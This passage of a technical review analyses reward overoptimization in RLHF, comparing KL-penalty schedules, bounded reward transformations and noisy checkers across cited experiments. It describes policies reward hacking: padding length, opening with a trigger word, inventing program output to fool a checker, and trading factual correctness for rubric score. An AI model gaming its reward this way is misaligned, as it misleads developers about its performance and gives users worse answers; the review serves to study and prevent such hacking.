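The example also explains the straight part of the measured curves. Under a constant β, the best policy raises the average gold reward to $1/\beta$ and the average proxy reward to $2/\beta$, at a KL divergence of $1/\beta^2$. Gold therefore equals $d$ and proxy equals $2d$. A perfect proxy would have raised gold to $1.41d$ at the same divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that no policy can earn more than this from normally distributed rewards at that divergence, however it uses the preference data. Their scaling law combines this square-root growth in the divergence with a ceiling set by the amount of preference data. They take its close fit to experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model as evidence that reward optimization resembles picking from normal variables with noisy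 comparisons.

But two straight lines never bend downward, so Gao and colleagues conclude that their falling curves require either a different kind of noise or a second cause.

### Outputs unlike the training data

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A 2018 taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant splits the law into four types. The first, regressional Goodhart, is selection on noise. Gao and colleagues hold another type, extremal Goodhart, mainly responsible for the decline. In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is extrapolating to outputs unlike its training data, and this danger led Stiennon and colleagues to penalize distance. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point at which length helps.

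The previous section's example showed that a proxy can be accurate on typical outputs and still overrate rare ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a more extreme case, in which a prediction model is accurate and calibrated on randomized data but makes its errors where data are sparse. The model predicts that its top-rated decision will do about as well as the true optimum, but the actual outcome of that decision is zero.

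Rafailov and colleagues give a small example for direct preference methods. A prompt has three possible responses. One labeler prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody rates the third. A policy fits these data perfectly as long as it treats the first two alike, so it can split all the probability between them or put nearly all of it on the third. In a small simulated environment, all three training methods moved probability onto sequences the data never covered.

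If the two causes are as Gao and colleagues suppose, they should respond differently to fresh data. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the proxy k times during optimization would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final gold reward but would not change the part due to noise. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, and they did not test it.

The remaining two types are causal and adversarial. In the causal type, a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. On a graph, this would look much like noise. In the adversarial type, the policy actively manipulates its proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their curves might not hold for stronger ones.

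An output can also be bad in ways the proxy doesn't score. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their medical policy, trained with the strong judge, against the model it started from. Judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but the same judges preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy's responses gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded a response for containing something, and very little penalized it for being wrong or bloated, so even a checker that applied the rubric without error would have approved most of these changes.

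### Whether the errors have heavy tails

In the example with normal distributions, a looser penalty always raised the gold reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) work out how much this result depends on the chance of very large errors. They write the proxy as true reward plus error and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential $e^{-tx}$. Financial returns are a standard example, whereas normal distributions are light-tailed.

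When the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any level of expected proxy reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under the reference policy, so that an error above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. Raising that chance to 1% and otherwise copying the reference policy adds about 15 points to the expected proxy reward, at a divergence of 0.15. Moving the threshold to a million and raising the chance to 1 in 100,000 adds the same 15 points at a divergence of only 0.0003. If the true reward has light tails, it can hardly change at so small a divergence. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the bound above allows a gain of 0.02. Kwa and colleagues use the term "catastrophic Goodhart" for this case, in which the proxy reward grows without limit at near-zero divergence while the true reward ends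 up no better than before training.

If the error is instead light-tailed and independent of the true reward, the true reward of the best policy grows without limit as β falls toward zero, provided the true reward has no upper limit. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the same difference between heavy-tailed and light-tailed error appears if one drops the KL penalty and keeps only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a rising threshold.

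These theorems show that certain policies exist, but training may not find them. A policy can't learn to favor a one-in-a-billion output until it has produced one. Kwa and colleagues themselves think reward and divergence would more likely grow together in practice.

Without the independence assumption, a higher proxy score can predict a worse output. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which true rewards are again normally distributed. The proxy is exact for outputs whose true reward lies outside the range from −1 to 1, but for the mediocre outputs inside that range its error has a standard deviation of 2. Although the errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward, mediocre outputs are so much more common than excellent ones that those with large positive errors dominate the top of the scale. Outputs with a proxy score of 2 have an average true reward of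 0.88. The average falls to 0.45 at a score of 3 and 0.29 at 4, which is a good argument for holding back the top scorers in this case. The reversal requires only a proxy that is noisier for mediocre outputs than for excellent ones.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, then compared the score distributions with normal and exponential distributions. The larger model's scores on the Llama texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's on random tokens. The larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise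 the average reward by less than 0.03 points.

That is decent evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in these two models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences. But light-tailed, independent errors should not produce the declines that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that whatever earns an output an undeserved score also tends to make it worse. They add that rewards from open-ended, real-world tasks may well have heavier tails than those from today's reward models.

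### Errors among the best outputs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, ask where on the scale an error does the most damage. Their theorem assumes that the gold rewards of the reference policy's outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy is a fixed function of the gold reward that only rearranges those values, so its scores are spread evenly too. Under a constant β, the KL divergence of the best policy is then the same whatever the errors are. Its expected gold reward is

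$$\frac{\int_0^1 g(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where $g(u)$ is the gold reward of outputs with proxy reward $u$. The factor $e^{u/\beta}$ comes straight from the formula for the best policy. At β = 0.1, an output at the top of the scale counts about 22,000 times as much as one at the bottom.

Zhang and colleagues compare two proxies, one that ranks some top share of outputs in reverse order and one that does the same to the worst share. The table shows their formula's results for a share of one half. Each gold reward is also the policy's win rate against the reference policy.

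| β | KL divergence | Correct proxy | Worst half reversed | Top half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

When the top half is reversed, the gold reward rises, peaks and falls back almost to where it began, much like the measured curves. The policy soon rarely produces the misranked outputs if the worst half is reversed instead. In general, reversing the top share $c$ lowers the gold reward by $e^{(1-c)/\beta}$ times as much as reversing the bottom share $c$. At $c = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 8,100.

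The theorem shows where errors do the most harm, not where they are most common. At a divergence of 0.04, it barely matters where they are. The assumptions also rule out exploits like the extra brackets and HTML tags that Ackermann and colleagues saw. Because the proxy is a function of the gold reward, all outputs of the same quality get the same score, so a single terrible answer can't score highly unless every equally bad answer does too. If only the top tenth is reversed, even a policy optimized as far as possible still beats 90% of the reference policy's outputs, whereas real exploits can be far worse.

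The paper tests the idea with rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, then refined it by looking for differences between pairs of responses from either a good model or a better, "great" one. For each kind of rubric, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter policy and had GPT-4.1 compare its answers with those of a stronger model. They also measured how often the rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of strong responses and on pairs of weak ones. All figures are percentages.

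| Rubric refined with | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs | Win rate, general | Win rate, health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.3 | 66.2 | 31.3 | 21.7 |
| One good pair | 42.2 | 67.9 | 33.5 | 22.4 |
| One great pair | 45.8 | 66.7 | 36.8 | 26.5 |
| Four great pairs | 49.2 | 68.9 | 38.7 | 31.4 |
| Four great, diverse pairs | 47.9 | 69.8 | 39.7 | 34.4 |

The second and third rows are the most informative. Compared with the good pair, the great pair made the rubric better on strong responses and slightly worse on weak ones, and the policy trained on the resulting rubric won more often. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics didn't decline until late in training. In the last row, however, agreement on strong pairs drops a little and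 the win rates still rise.

### Reading errors at a score from a curve

The agreement figures in that table are the closest this literature has to a direct answer, and they support the view that proxies are worse at the top, with 40% agreement on strong pairs and 66% on weak ones. But Zhang and colleagues counted ties as mistakes, and two strong responses often satisfy the same criteria. Much of the difference could therefore come from the rubric giving excellent and very good responses the same score, rather than preferring the worse one. A tie gives the policy no reason to move toward either response, so there is nothing for a tighter constraint to prevent.

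The curves against KL divergence are less direct evidence on this question because each point averages over all of a policy's outputs at that stage, both high-scoring and low-scoring. As training goes on, the scores rise and the outputs also become less like the proxy's training data, and either change could lower the gold reward. A result from Gao and colleagues helps separate the two. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of divergence, reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike, but not identical. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward and then reached a higher gold peak, so the same proxy score corresponded to different gold rewards depending on which method produced it.

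The relationship between proxy and gold scores is even less regular on single prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score fell and then rose as the proxy score increased. The best of 10 outputs was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

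A coefficient that depends on the proxy score can only correct errors that the score predicts. If the errors come from unfamiliar outputs, an output's probability ratio or distance from the training data may predict them better, since familiar outputs can also earn top scores. Testing this would require gold labels for outputs at each proxy score, sampled from the policy at several stages of training. If gold reward at a fixed proxy score fell as training proceeded, that would suggest unfamiliar outputs are the problem, whereas a fall in gold reward as the proxy score rose within a single stage would support tightening the constraint at high scores.

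## When does weakening the constraint at high scores help?

Some proxies are mostly accurate about their highest-scoring outputs, and in those cases the KL penalty makes it harder for the policy to learn good outputs. An output far better than the reference policy's usual work is normally rare under that policy, so the trained policy has to move far from it to make the output common. Under the standard objective, making a one-in-a-million solution the usual answer incurs a penalty of about 13.8β reward points, whether the solution is excellent or exploits a flaw in the proxy. A weakening rule removes much of that penalty when the output's proxy score is high.

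Such a rule also raises the penalty on low-scoring outputs, for a separate reason. Training takes probability away from outputs that score below average, and that probability can move to any other output, including gibberish. A stronger penalty there keeps the policy close to a model that at least writes coherently until the policy learns to produce something better.

A constant penalty gives the most proxy reward for a given KL divergence, so a penalty that weakens at high scores can do better only if the proxy scores the best outputs too low or training stops before it converges.

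### How ADRPO sets the penalty

Fan and colleagues call their weakening rule ADRPO. For each prompt, ADRPO samples a batch of outputs from the current policy and computes each output's advantage $A$ from the proxy's scores. It clips $A$ to the range from $-\beta_0$ to $\beta_0$, then uses $\beta_0 - A$ as that output's penalty coefficient.

The coefficient therefore runs from zero, for outputs that beat the average by $\beta_0$ or more, up to $2\beta_0$. An average output gets $\beta_0$, the same value as in the fixed-penalty baselines. Without the clip, the coefficient would turn negative for the best outputs and reward the policy for moving away from the reference.

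They set $\beta_0 = 1$ for images and 0.04 for language and audio models. At 0.04, the rule is much less gradual than the formula suggests. GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, so a typical advantage is around 1 in size, about 25 times the clip. As a result, the penalty is zero for nearly every above-average output and doubled for nearly every below-average one.

### Images, text and audio

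The image experiments fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3, a 2-billion-parameter model. The proxy was the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its caption. The model turns noise into an image by following a learned velocity field, and the penalty was the average squared difference between its field and the reference model's, rather than a KL divergence. The table compares ADRPO with an earlier method that uses the same penalty with a fixed coefficient.

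| Measure | Before training | Fixed penalty | ADRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score (the proxy) | 29.27 | 31.42 | 32.97 |
| Diversity | 5.08 | 3.86 | 5.13 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.53 | 5.29 | 6.27 |
| BLIP score | 0.501 | 0.542 | 0.567 |
| ImageReward | 0.97 | 1.22 | 1.61 |
| PickScore | 20.81 | 20.97 | 22.78 |

The other measures all rose along with the CLIP score, which is evidence against reward hacking in this task. If the extra CLIP score had come from exploiting flaws in CLIP, they should have stalled or dropped, as the aesthetic score did under the fixed penalty. Two of them, ImageReward and PickScore, are models trained on people's choices between images. But all the measures are automatic, so they could share some of CLIP's flaws.

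The result is weaker evidence about the weakening rule itself, because the two methods also use different losses. The fixed-penalty method gives each image a nonnegative weight, so bad images only count for less, whereas ADRPO weights images by advantage and pushes the policy away from bad ones. The comparison has no run with the new loss and a constant penalty, so either change could have produced the gain.

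In their language experiments, Fan and colleagues varied only the penalty. They trained two small models, Qwen2 with 0.5 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 0.6 billion, using GRPO with either the fixed coefficient or their own. On Qwen3, their rule ended with five times the baseline's reward. That ratio means little, because a reward model learned from comparisons has no natural zero. The reward also came from RM-Gemma-2B, the same reward model used for training. Removing the penalty from the better half of the outputs should raise this proxy reward whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. So in the experiment that isolates the rule on a hackable score, Fan and colleagues did not check whether the policy hacked it.

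For audio, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni, a 7-billion-parameter model, on multiple-choice questions about recordings, rewarding it for correct answers and the right format. On a separate benchmark of 1,000 questions, accuracy was 68.6% before training, 74.2% after ordinary GRPO and 76.0% after ADRPO. Compared with GRPO, ADRPO scored 4.8 points higher on sounds and 1.2 higher on speech, but 0.6 lower on music. Its overall lead of 1.8 points, or 18 questions, could easily be luck, because each overall score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The result is slightly more credible because the researchers tried three clipping ranges and all three beat GRPO, with totals between 75.7% and 76.1%.

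Doubling the clip let the coefficient go negative, and accuracy on speech fell below the baseline's. Halving it kept the coefficient between 0.02 and 0.06 and gave the highest total, so the improvement didn't require setting the penalty to zero for the best answers. Because a wrong answer couldn't earn the reward for correctness, the audio task tests whether weakening the constraint speeds up learning from a good proxy, but it hardly tests reward hacking.

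### When a high score becomes ordinary

A rule based on advantage behaves differently from one based on score. Suppose an exploit makes up 1% of the reference policy's outputs and scores 1, while everything else scores 0. If the policy produces the exploit a fraction $p$ of the time, the exploit's advantage is $1-p$. With $\beta_0 = 1$, its coefficient is $p$, so the exploit is barely penalized while it is rare, and the penalty returns as it spreads.

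If we put these coefficients into the earlier condition for the best policy and solve for $p$, the exploit settles at about 22% of outputs, compared with 2.7% under a constant β of 1. A rule based on the score, with coefficient $1 - r$, would never penalize the exploit, which would settle at about 64%. Using the advantage therefore limits the exploit, but it does so late and leaves the exploit about eight times as common as the constant penalty would.

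The strength of the brake also depends on the settings. With the clip at 0.04, the exploit in this example goes unpenalized until it makes up 96% of outputs. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, weakens the brake further. With right-or-wrong scores and groups of ordinary size, the penalty returns only when every output in the group gets the same score. With a reward model's continuous scores, it may never return for the highest-scoring outputs. Even if every output in a group is a version of the same exploit, some score slightly higher than others, and dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns those differences into large advantages.

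That leaves the policy free to escalate. If a reward model gives higher scores to long answers, an unusually long one gets a high advantage and a low penalty. Once long answers become normal, they lose that advantage, but even longer ones then get the same high advantage and low penalty. This loss of advantage limits a single exploit with a fixed reward but does little against one that can always go further. The rule also penalizes outputs least when they score far above the policy's current level, and these are often the outputs least like the reward model's training data.

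In *EXPO*, Lin, Gong and colleagues (2026) adjust the constraint for the whole batch, raising the coefficient on the KL penalty as the share of correct answers rises. They argue that when the model fails most problems, the reference policy is a poor guide and shouldn't hold it back, but that once the model mostly succeeds, the penalty should protect what it has learned.

This rule partly agrees with ADRPO, though it looks like the opposite. Both relax the penalty on correct answers when the model rarely solves the problems in a batch, and both restore it as success becomes common. They differ on wrong answers in a hard batch, where ADRPO sets the coefficient above $\beta_0$ and EXPO sets it low. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest, the model solved 63.3% of problems at least once in 32 attempts with GRPO and 76.7% with EXPO. That is four more problems out of 30, and EXPO also changed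 which questions the model practiced on.

### Rewards that are nearly exact

When a program can check the answer, the main reason for holding back the highest-scoring outputs disappears, but there is also little need for a special rule. There are only two possible scores, so all correct outputs share one coefficient and all wrong outputs share another. The best policy therefore multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor, and some constant β gives exactly the same policy. The audio task was of this kind apart from its format reward, so a constant coefficient somewhat below 0.04 might have done as well as ADRPO, but Fan and colleagues compared ADRPO only against 0.04.

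Many developers go further and drop the penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the view that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. For example, if the policy's divergence from the reference averages just 0.001 per token, a solution of 10,000 tokens accumulates a divergence of 10. At β = 0.1, the penalty is then 1, which cancels the entire reward for a correct answer. The penalty is less severe in implementations that average it over tokens. The experiment by Ackermann and colleagues also suggests that the penalty can be too conservative, since it lowered accuracy when a rule checked the answers.

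Lin and colleagues say that rule-based rewards avoid reward hacking, and they name DAPO, a variant of GRPO, as a recipe that removes the penalty. They also think this trades stability for exploration. A right-or-wrong reward has a built-in stopping point that a reward model lacks. Once the policy solves a question every time, all its outputs score 1, so all the advantages are zero and the question stops changing the policy.

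The penalty still preserves variety. Without it, a policy that always gives the same correct solution gets the same reward as one that gives a hundred different correct solutions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* proves that as a constant β shrinks toward zero, the best policy approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. If β is exactly zero, or if a weakening rule lowers the coefficient to zero for correct answers, the objective no longer favors that policy over the one that repeats a single solution.

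A very small β may not help in practice, because a real model can't represent the ideal policy exactly. The same work gives an example with five possible outputs, three of them correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the correct answers in almost their original proportions. Another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer 88% of the time. The second scores higher on the standard objective once β falls below about 0.064. The lost variety may not matter to a user who needs one correct answer, but it would hurt a later training run that needs varied attempts to learn from.

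### Checkers that make mistakes

Few checkers are exact. Unit tests miss bugs, and answer-matching rules reject correct answers in an unexpected format. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze a checker that makes such errors at random. Everything depends on

$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate}$$

where the first rate is the share of correct outputs it accepts and the second the share of wrong outputs it accepts. The effect is easy to see in the standard objective. Random errors average out, so correct outputs earn the true-positive rate on average and wrong ones earn the false-positive rate. A constant penalty then multiplies the odds of a correct output over a wrong one by $e^{J/\beta}$. At β = 0.1 that factor is about 20 when J = 0.3 and about 0.37 when J = −0.1.

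Lowering β therefore helps whenever J is positive, even with a poor checker, and does harm whenever J is negative. Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion for GRPO's dynamics. Without a penalty, wrong answers eventually die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. With a penalty, their share settles somewhere in between, so a misleading checker doesn't cause a total collapse, but some wrong answers persist even when the checker is informative.

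They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs, with no KL penalty and with test results flipped at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
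| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues also predict that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, only more slowly. Their runs don't confirm this, because they stopped after two passes through the data, when the curves were still apart.

Real checkers tend to repeat the same mistake on the same kind of output. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by using DAPO to train two models on sums of decimal numbers. Random errors only slowed learning. A checker that consistently rejected correct answers in one common format also only slowed it, because the models learned to avoid that format.

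Consistent false positives were much worse. One checker accepted any output containing the word "Certainly". The models learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly, but their accuracy leveled off below what clean training reached. When the word was "python", they learned to write code and then make up its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero. Another checker accepted answers that were close to correct. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost everything scored 1 and learning stalled.

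Measuring J before training wouldn't have predicted this. Few outputs contain a trigger word at first, so the false-positive rate is low and J looks excellent. Training then makes the trigger common, and the rate climbs. Egashira and colleagues found that a complete collapse can start from a very low false-positive rate. For a weakening rule, a checker's average accuracy therefore matters less than whether the policy can learn to produce the outputs it misjudges. Once every output contains the trigger, all the advantages are zero and ADRPO would restore its penalty to $\beta_0$, but a constant penalty would have been at that level from the start.

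### Looking for one best answer

Scientific discovery gives perhaps the best reason to favor high scores. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, keep training a language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on one problem at a time, such as writing a faster program for a graphics processor. Nobody uses the policy afterwards. A run that fails thousands of times and succeeds once has done its job, so they replace the average reward with

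$$\log E\!\left[e^{\kappa R}\right]$$

where $R$ is the reward and κ controls how much the best outcomes count. With κ near zero, this ranks policies by their average reward. As κ grows, only the maximum matters. Take a policy that always scores 1 and another that scores 3 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The first has the higher average, but at κ = 2 the objective gives it 2.0 and the second 3.7.

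In training, each attempt gets a weight proportional to $e^{\kappa R}$. Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trouble finding one κ that worked throughout. A large value made early training unstable, and a small one left almost no signal later, when improvements had become tiny. So for each group of attempts, they raise κ until the weights have a KL divergence of ln 2 from equal weights, the same divergence as ignoring half the attempts and weighting the rest equally.

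The budget limits the influence of a single extreme score. If one of 64 attempts gets an enormous reward and the other 63 tie, the outlier receives about 31% of the total weight, and a reward a thousand times larger would not increase its share. The method also keeps an ordinary penalty for leaving the starting model, with a constant coefficient of 0.1 on most tasks. It favors the top scores through the objective, without weakening the penalty on them.

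On one programming task, the researchers varied the objective and kept the search procedure the same. The best human entry ran in 1,371 microseconds.

| Training objective | Best program, microseconds |
|---|---|
| Best outcome, κ set by the budget | 1,203 |
| Best outcome, κ = 2 | 1,484 |
| Average reward | 1,986 |
| No training, search only | 2,061 |

These are single runs, but the differences are large. The method also improved the upper bound in a number-theory problem posed by Erdős in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

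The rewards in these tasks are about as trustworthy as rewards get, because a mathematical construction either proves the bound or earns zero, and a program must pass correctness tests before its speed counts. Even so, there were small gaps between the score and the real goal. The programming contest's organizers noted that the winning program stores intermediate values at low precision, which is within the contest's tolerances but could cause numerical problems in full workloads. On a task of removing noise from genetic data, the method raised the benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71, but an outside biologist cautioned that better scores on such metrics may not lead to better biology.

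### Optimism with fresh labels

Before submitting a program, Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the 20 with the best scores, timed each of them three more times and chose the fastest on average. Some of the 20 had presumably scored well because of lucky timing. Measuring them again removes most of that luck and takes only 60 short runs. Their search works similarly. It usually starts from solutions with high rewards, but once it has built on a solution, it ranks that solution by the best result that came from it, so a promising solution that led only to poor results drops down the list.

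This suggests a general argument for pursuing high scores. The policy gains if the score is right, and if the score is wrong, someone finds out and can correct the proxy. A cautious policy might never produce the output that reveals the mistake. In the earlier example with three outputs, if people label 20 fresh outputs from each policy, the chance that they see the exploit at least once is 99% under the weakening rule, 72% under the constant penalty and 52% under the tightening rule. Much of that difference comes from how far each policy moved. At equal KL divergence the chances are 99%, 96% and 83%, so people would find the mistake nearly as often with a smaller constant β as with a weakening rule.

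The argument holds only if developers retrain the proxy on labels from a source that doesn't overrate the exploit, and do so before anyone relies on the policy. Gao and colleagues calculated that repeated retraining should raise the final gold reward, but they didn't test it. Scoring new outputs with the same proxy doesn't meet this condition. Fan and colleagues present ADRPO as a way to balance exploration and exploitation, but in their language experiments a reward model that overrated an output would keep overrating it however often the policy produced it.

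## What is gained by tightening the constraint, or capping the reward, at high scores?

ADRPO frees the highest-scoring outputs from the penalty. Kang and colleagues, who train models to find elements in screenshots, do the reverse, because they expect overoptimization to come mainly from high-scoring responses. They also worry that an ordinary KL penalty barely touches some of these responses. If the reference policy already produces a response often, that response can earn a high reward without adding much divergence. Under their rule, which they call the Adversarial KL Factor, each response contributes

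$$A_i - \frac{r_i}{m}\,\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

to the objective. Here $A_i$ is the response's advantage, $r_i$ its reward and $m = 2$ the maximum.

The worry about low divergence is a weak reason for the rule. A response adds little divergence when the policy hasn't made it much more likely, so there is little change to restrain. Rescaling a near-zero penalty also leaves it near zero.

The rule is gentler than its name suggests. A response can earn up to 1 point for format and 1 for accuracy, so a well-formatted correct response gets the full β and a well-formatted wrong one gets half. The rule therefore penalizes perfect responses as strongly as a constant β would, and all others less strongly.

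Kang and colleagues tested it on ScreenSpot, a benchmark of instructions for mobile, desktop and web screens. They trained a version of the Qwen2.5-VL model for 500 steps at each setting.

| β | Adversarial KL Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | No | 83.4% |
| 0 | No | 84.7% |
| 0.0001 | No | 85.6% |
| 0.0001 | Yes | 87.4% |
| 0.000001 | Yes | 77.5% |

Kang and colleagues credit the factor with a gain of 1.8 points and read the last row as a sign that β can be too small. But a β of zero gave 84.7%. At a β of one millionth, the penalty on a response that has become a hundred times more likely is only about 0.000005, while advantages are typically around 1 in size. That run should have behaved almost exactly like the run without a penalty, yet it scored 7.2 points lower. Most likely, accuracy varies a great deal from run to run. Another of their results also suggests this, since sampling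 eight responses per prompt instead of six lowered accuracy from 87.4% to 83.9%, although larger groups should make the advantages more accurate. With one figure per setting and no error bars, a gain of 1.8 points could easily be luck.

Even a solid gain would reveal little about reward hacking. The accuracy reward and the benchmark both check whether the predicted point falls inside the target's box, so the policy can't earn the accuracy reward with a click that the benchmark would count as wrong. Also, once the policy has learned the format, nearly all its responses score either 1 or 2, and with only two scores, some constant β gives the same best policy as a β that varies with the score.

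### Flattening the top of the reward scale

Tightening the penalty at high scores has the same effect on the best policy as compressing the top of the reward scale, and several researchers have compressed the scale directly. An early derivation comes from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*. They call a response good if people would prefer it to some comparison response. If $r$ is the response's score and $r_c$ the comparison's, the reward model puts the probability of this at $\sigma(r-r_c)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. They want a policy that multiplies each response's reference probability by its probability of being good, raised to some power. A KL-penalized objective produces exactly that policy if the reward is

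$$R = \log \sigma(r - r_c)$$

Suppose one response has a 99% chance of beating the comparison and another has a 99.9% chance. At β = 1, the raw scores multiply the odds of the second over the first by about 10, and the transformed scores multiply them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can tell two such responses apart. People would struggle too, because in 100 comparisons the first response would lose about once and the second would probably never lose.

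The transformation also stops an excellent score on one quality from making up for a poor score on another. A response with a 90% chance of beating the comparison on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness has the same total raw score as one with chances of 45% and 99%. Adding the log-sigmoid rewards is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which favors the balanced response by a factor of 1.8.

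The transformed reward depends on the reference score each response is compared with. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used the scores of stock refusals. For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and used the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. When they trained a small PaLM 2 model at many penalty strengths, the transformed reward gave better win rates than the original reward for the same KL divergence. However, one of the two evaluators was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy, so it may share some of the proxy's flaws.

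*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* drops the logarithm and uses $\sigma(r-r_c)$, averaged over one or more responses from the starting model. The reward is then the predicted chance of beating the starting model, a number between 0 and 1. The researchers chose this shape because they wanted a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off.

They bound the reward because of its effect on the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward. Very large rewards make the critic's targets erratic, which makes the advantages unreliable. They prove that bounded rewards keep the variance of those targets below $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where γ is the discount on later rewards. At the γ of 0.999 in their experiments, that limit is a million, so the theorem guarantees very little, and support for the bound has to come from the training runs. The second principle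 comes from their observation that low scores are safer to optimize than high ones.

The table shows how much reward a response gains per extra point of proxy score, starting from different distances above or below the comparison.

| Starting point | Raw score | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 below | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Equal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 above | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 5 above | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

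The two transformations are nearly identical at high scores. At very low scores, the log-sigmoid still gives almost full credit for an improvement, while the sigmoid gives very little. Neither is ever completely flat, so β still matters. With β = 0.005, as in the sigmoid experiments, moving from 5 to 6 points above the comparison multiplies a response's relative odds under the best policy by about 2.3, whereas with raw scores the factor would be $e^{200}$.

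### Training with bounded rewards

The simplest test in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* replaced every score above 5 with 5. Over two passes through the data, this reduced hacking, much as a stronger KL penalty did. The paper then compared several transformations of the reward by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass. A language model judged the trained models' responses against the starting model's, with an adjustment for length, and also graded answers to MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, out of 10.

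| Reward | Win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.3 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.9 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.1 |

Policies trained on the raw reward collapsed completely. One, asked for slides on chip design in aerospace, wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and "cosmic threads".

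Clipping did no better, even though it bounds the reward at every moment. This is probably because the ceiling rises with the running mean as the policy learns to score higher, so there is always more reward to gain. A useful cap has to be tied to something fixed, such as the starting model's responses.

Rescaling the reward between its minimum and maximum did nearly as well as the sigmoid without flattening the reward at high scores, which makes the second principle look less important. Shrinking all the scores acts like raising β, so much of the improvement over the raw reward may come from a stronger penalty relative to the reward. The sigmoid pulled ahead only in a second pass of training, when the win rate fell with the rescaled reward but held steady with the sigmoid.

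The table also exaggerates the gain from shaping, because it shows every policy at the same late point in training. The researchers acknowledge that the sigmoid had little effect on the best checkpoint's win rate. It mainly gave developers a longer period in which they could safely stop training.

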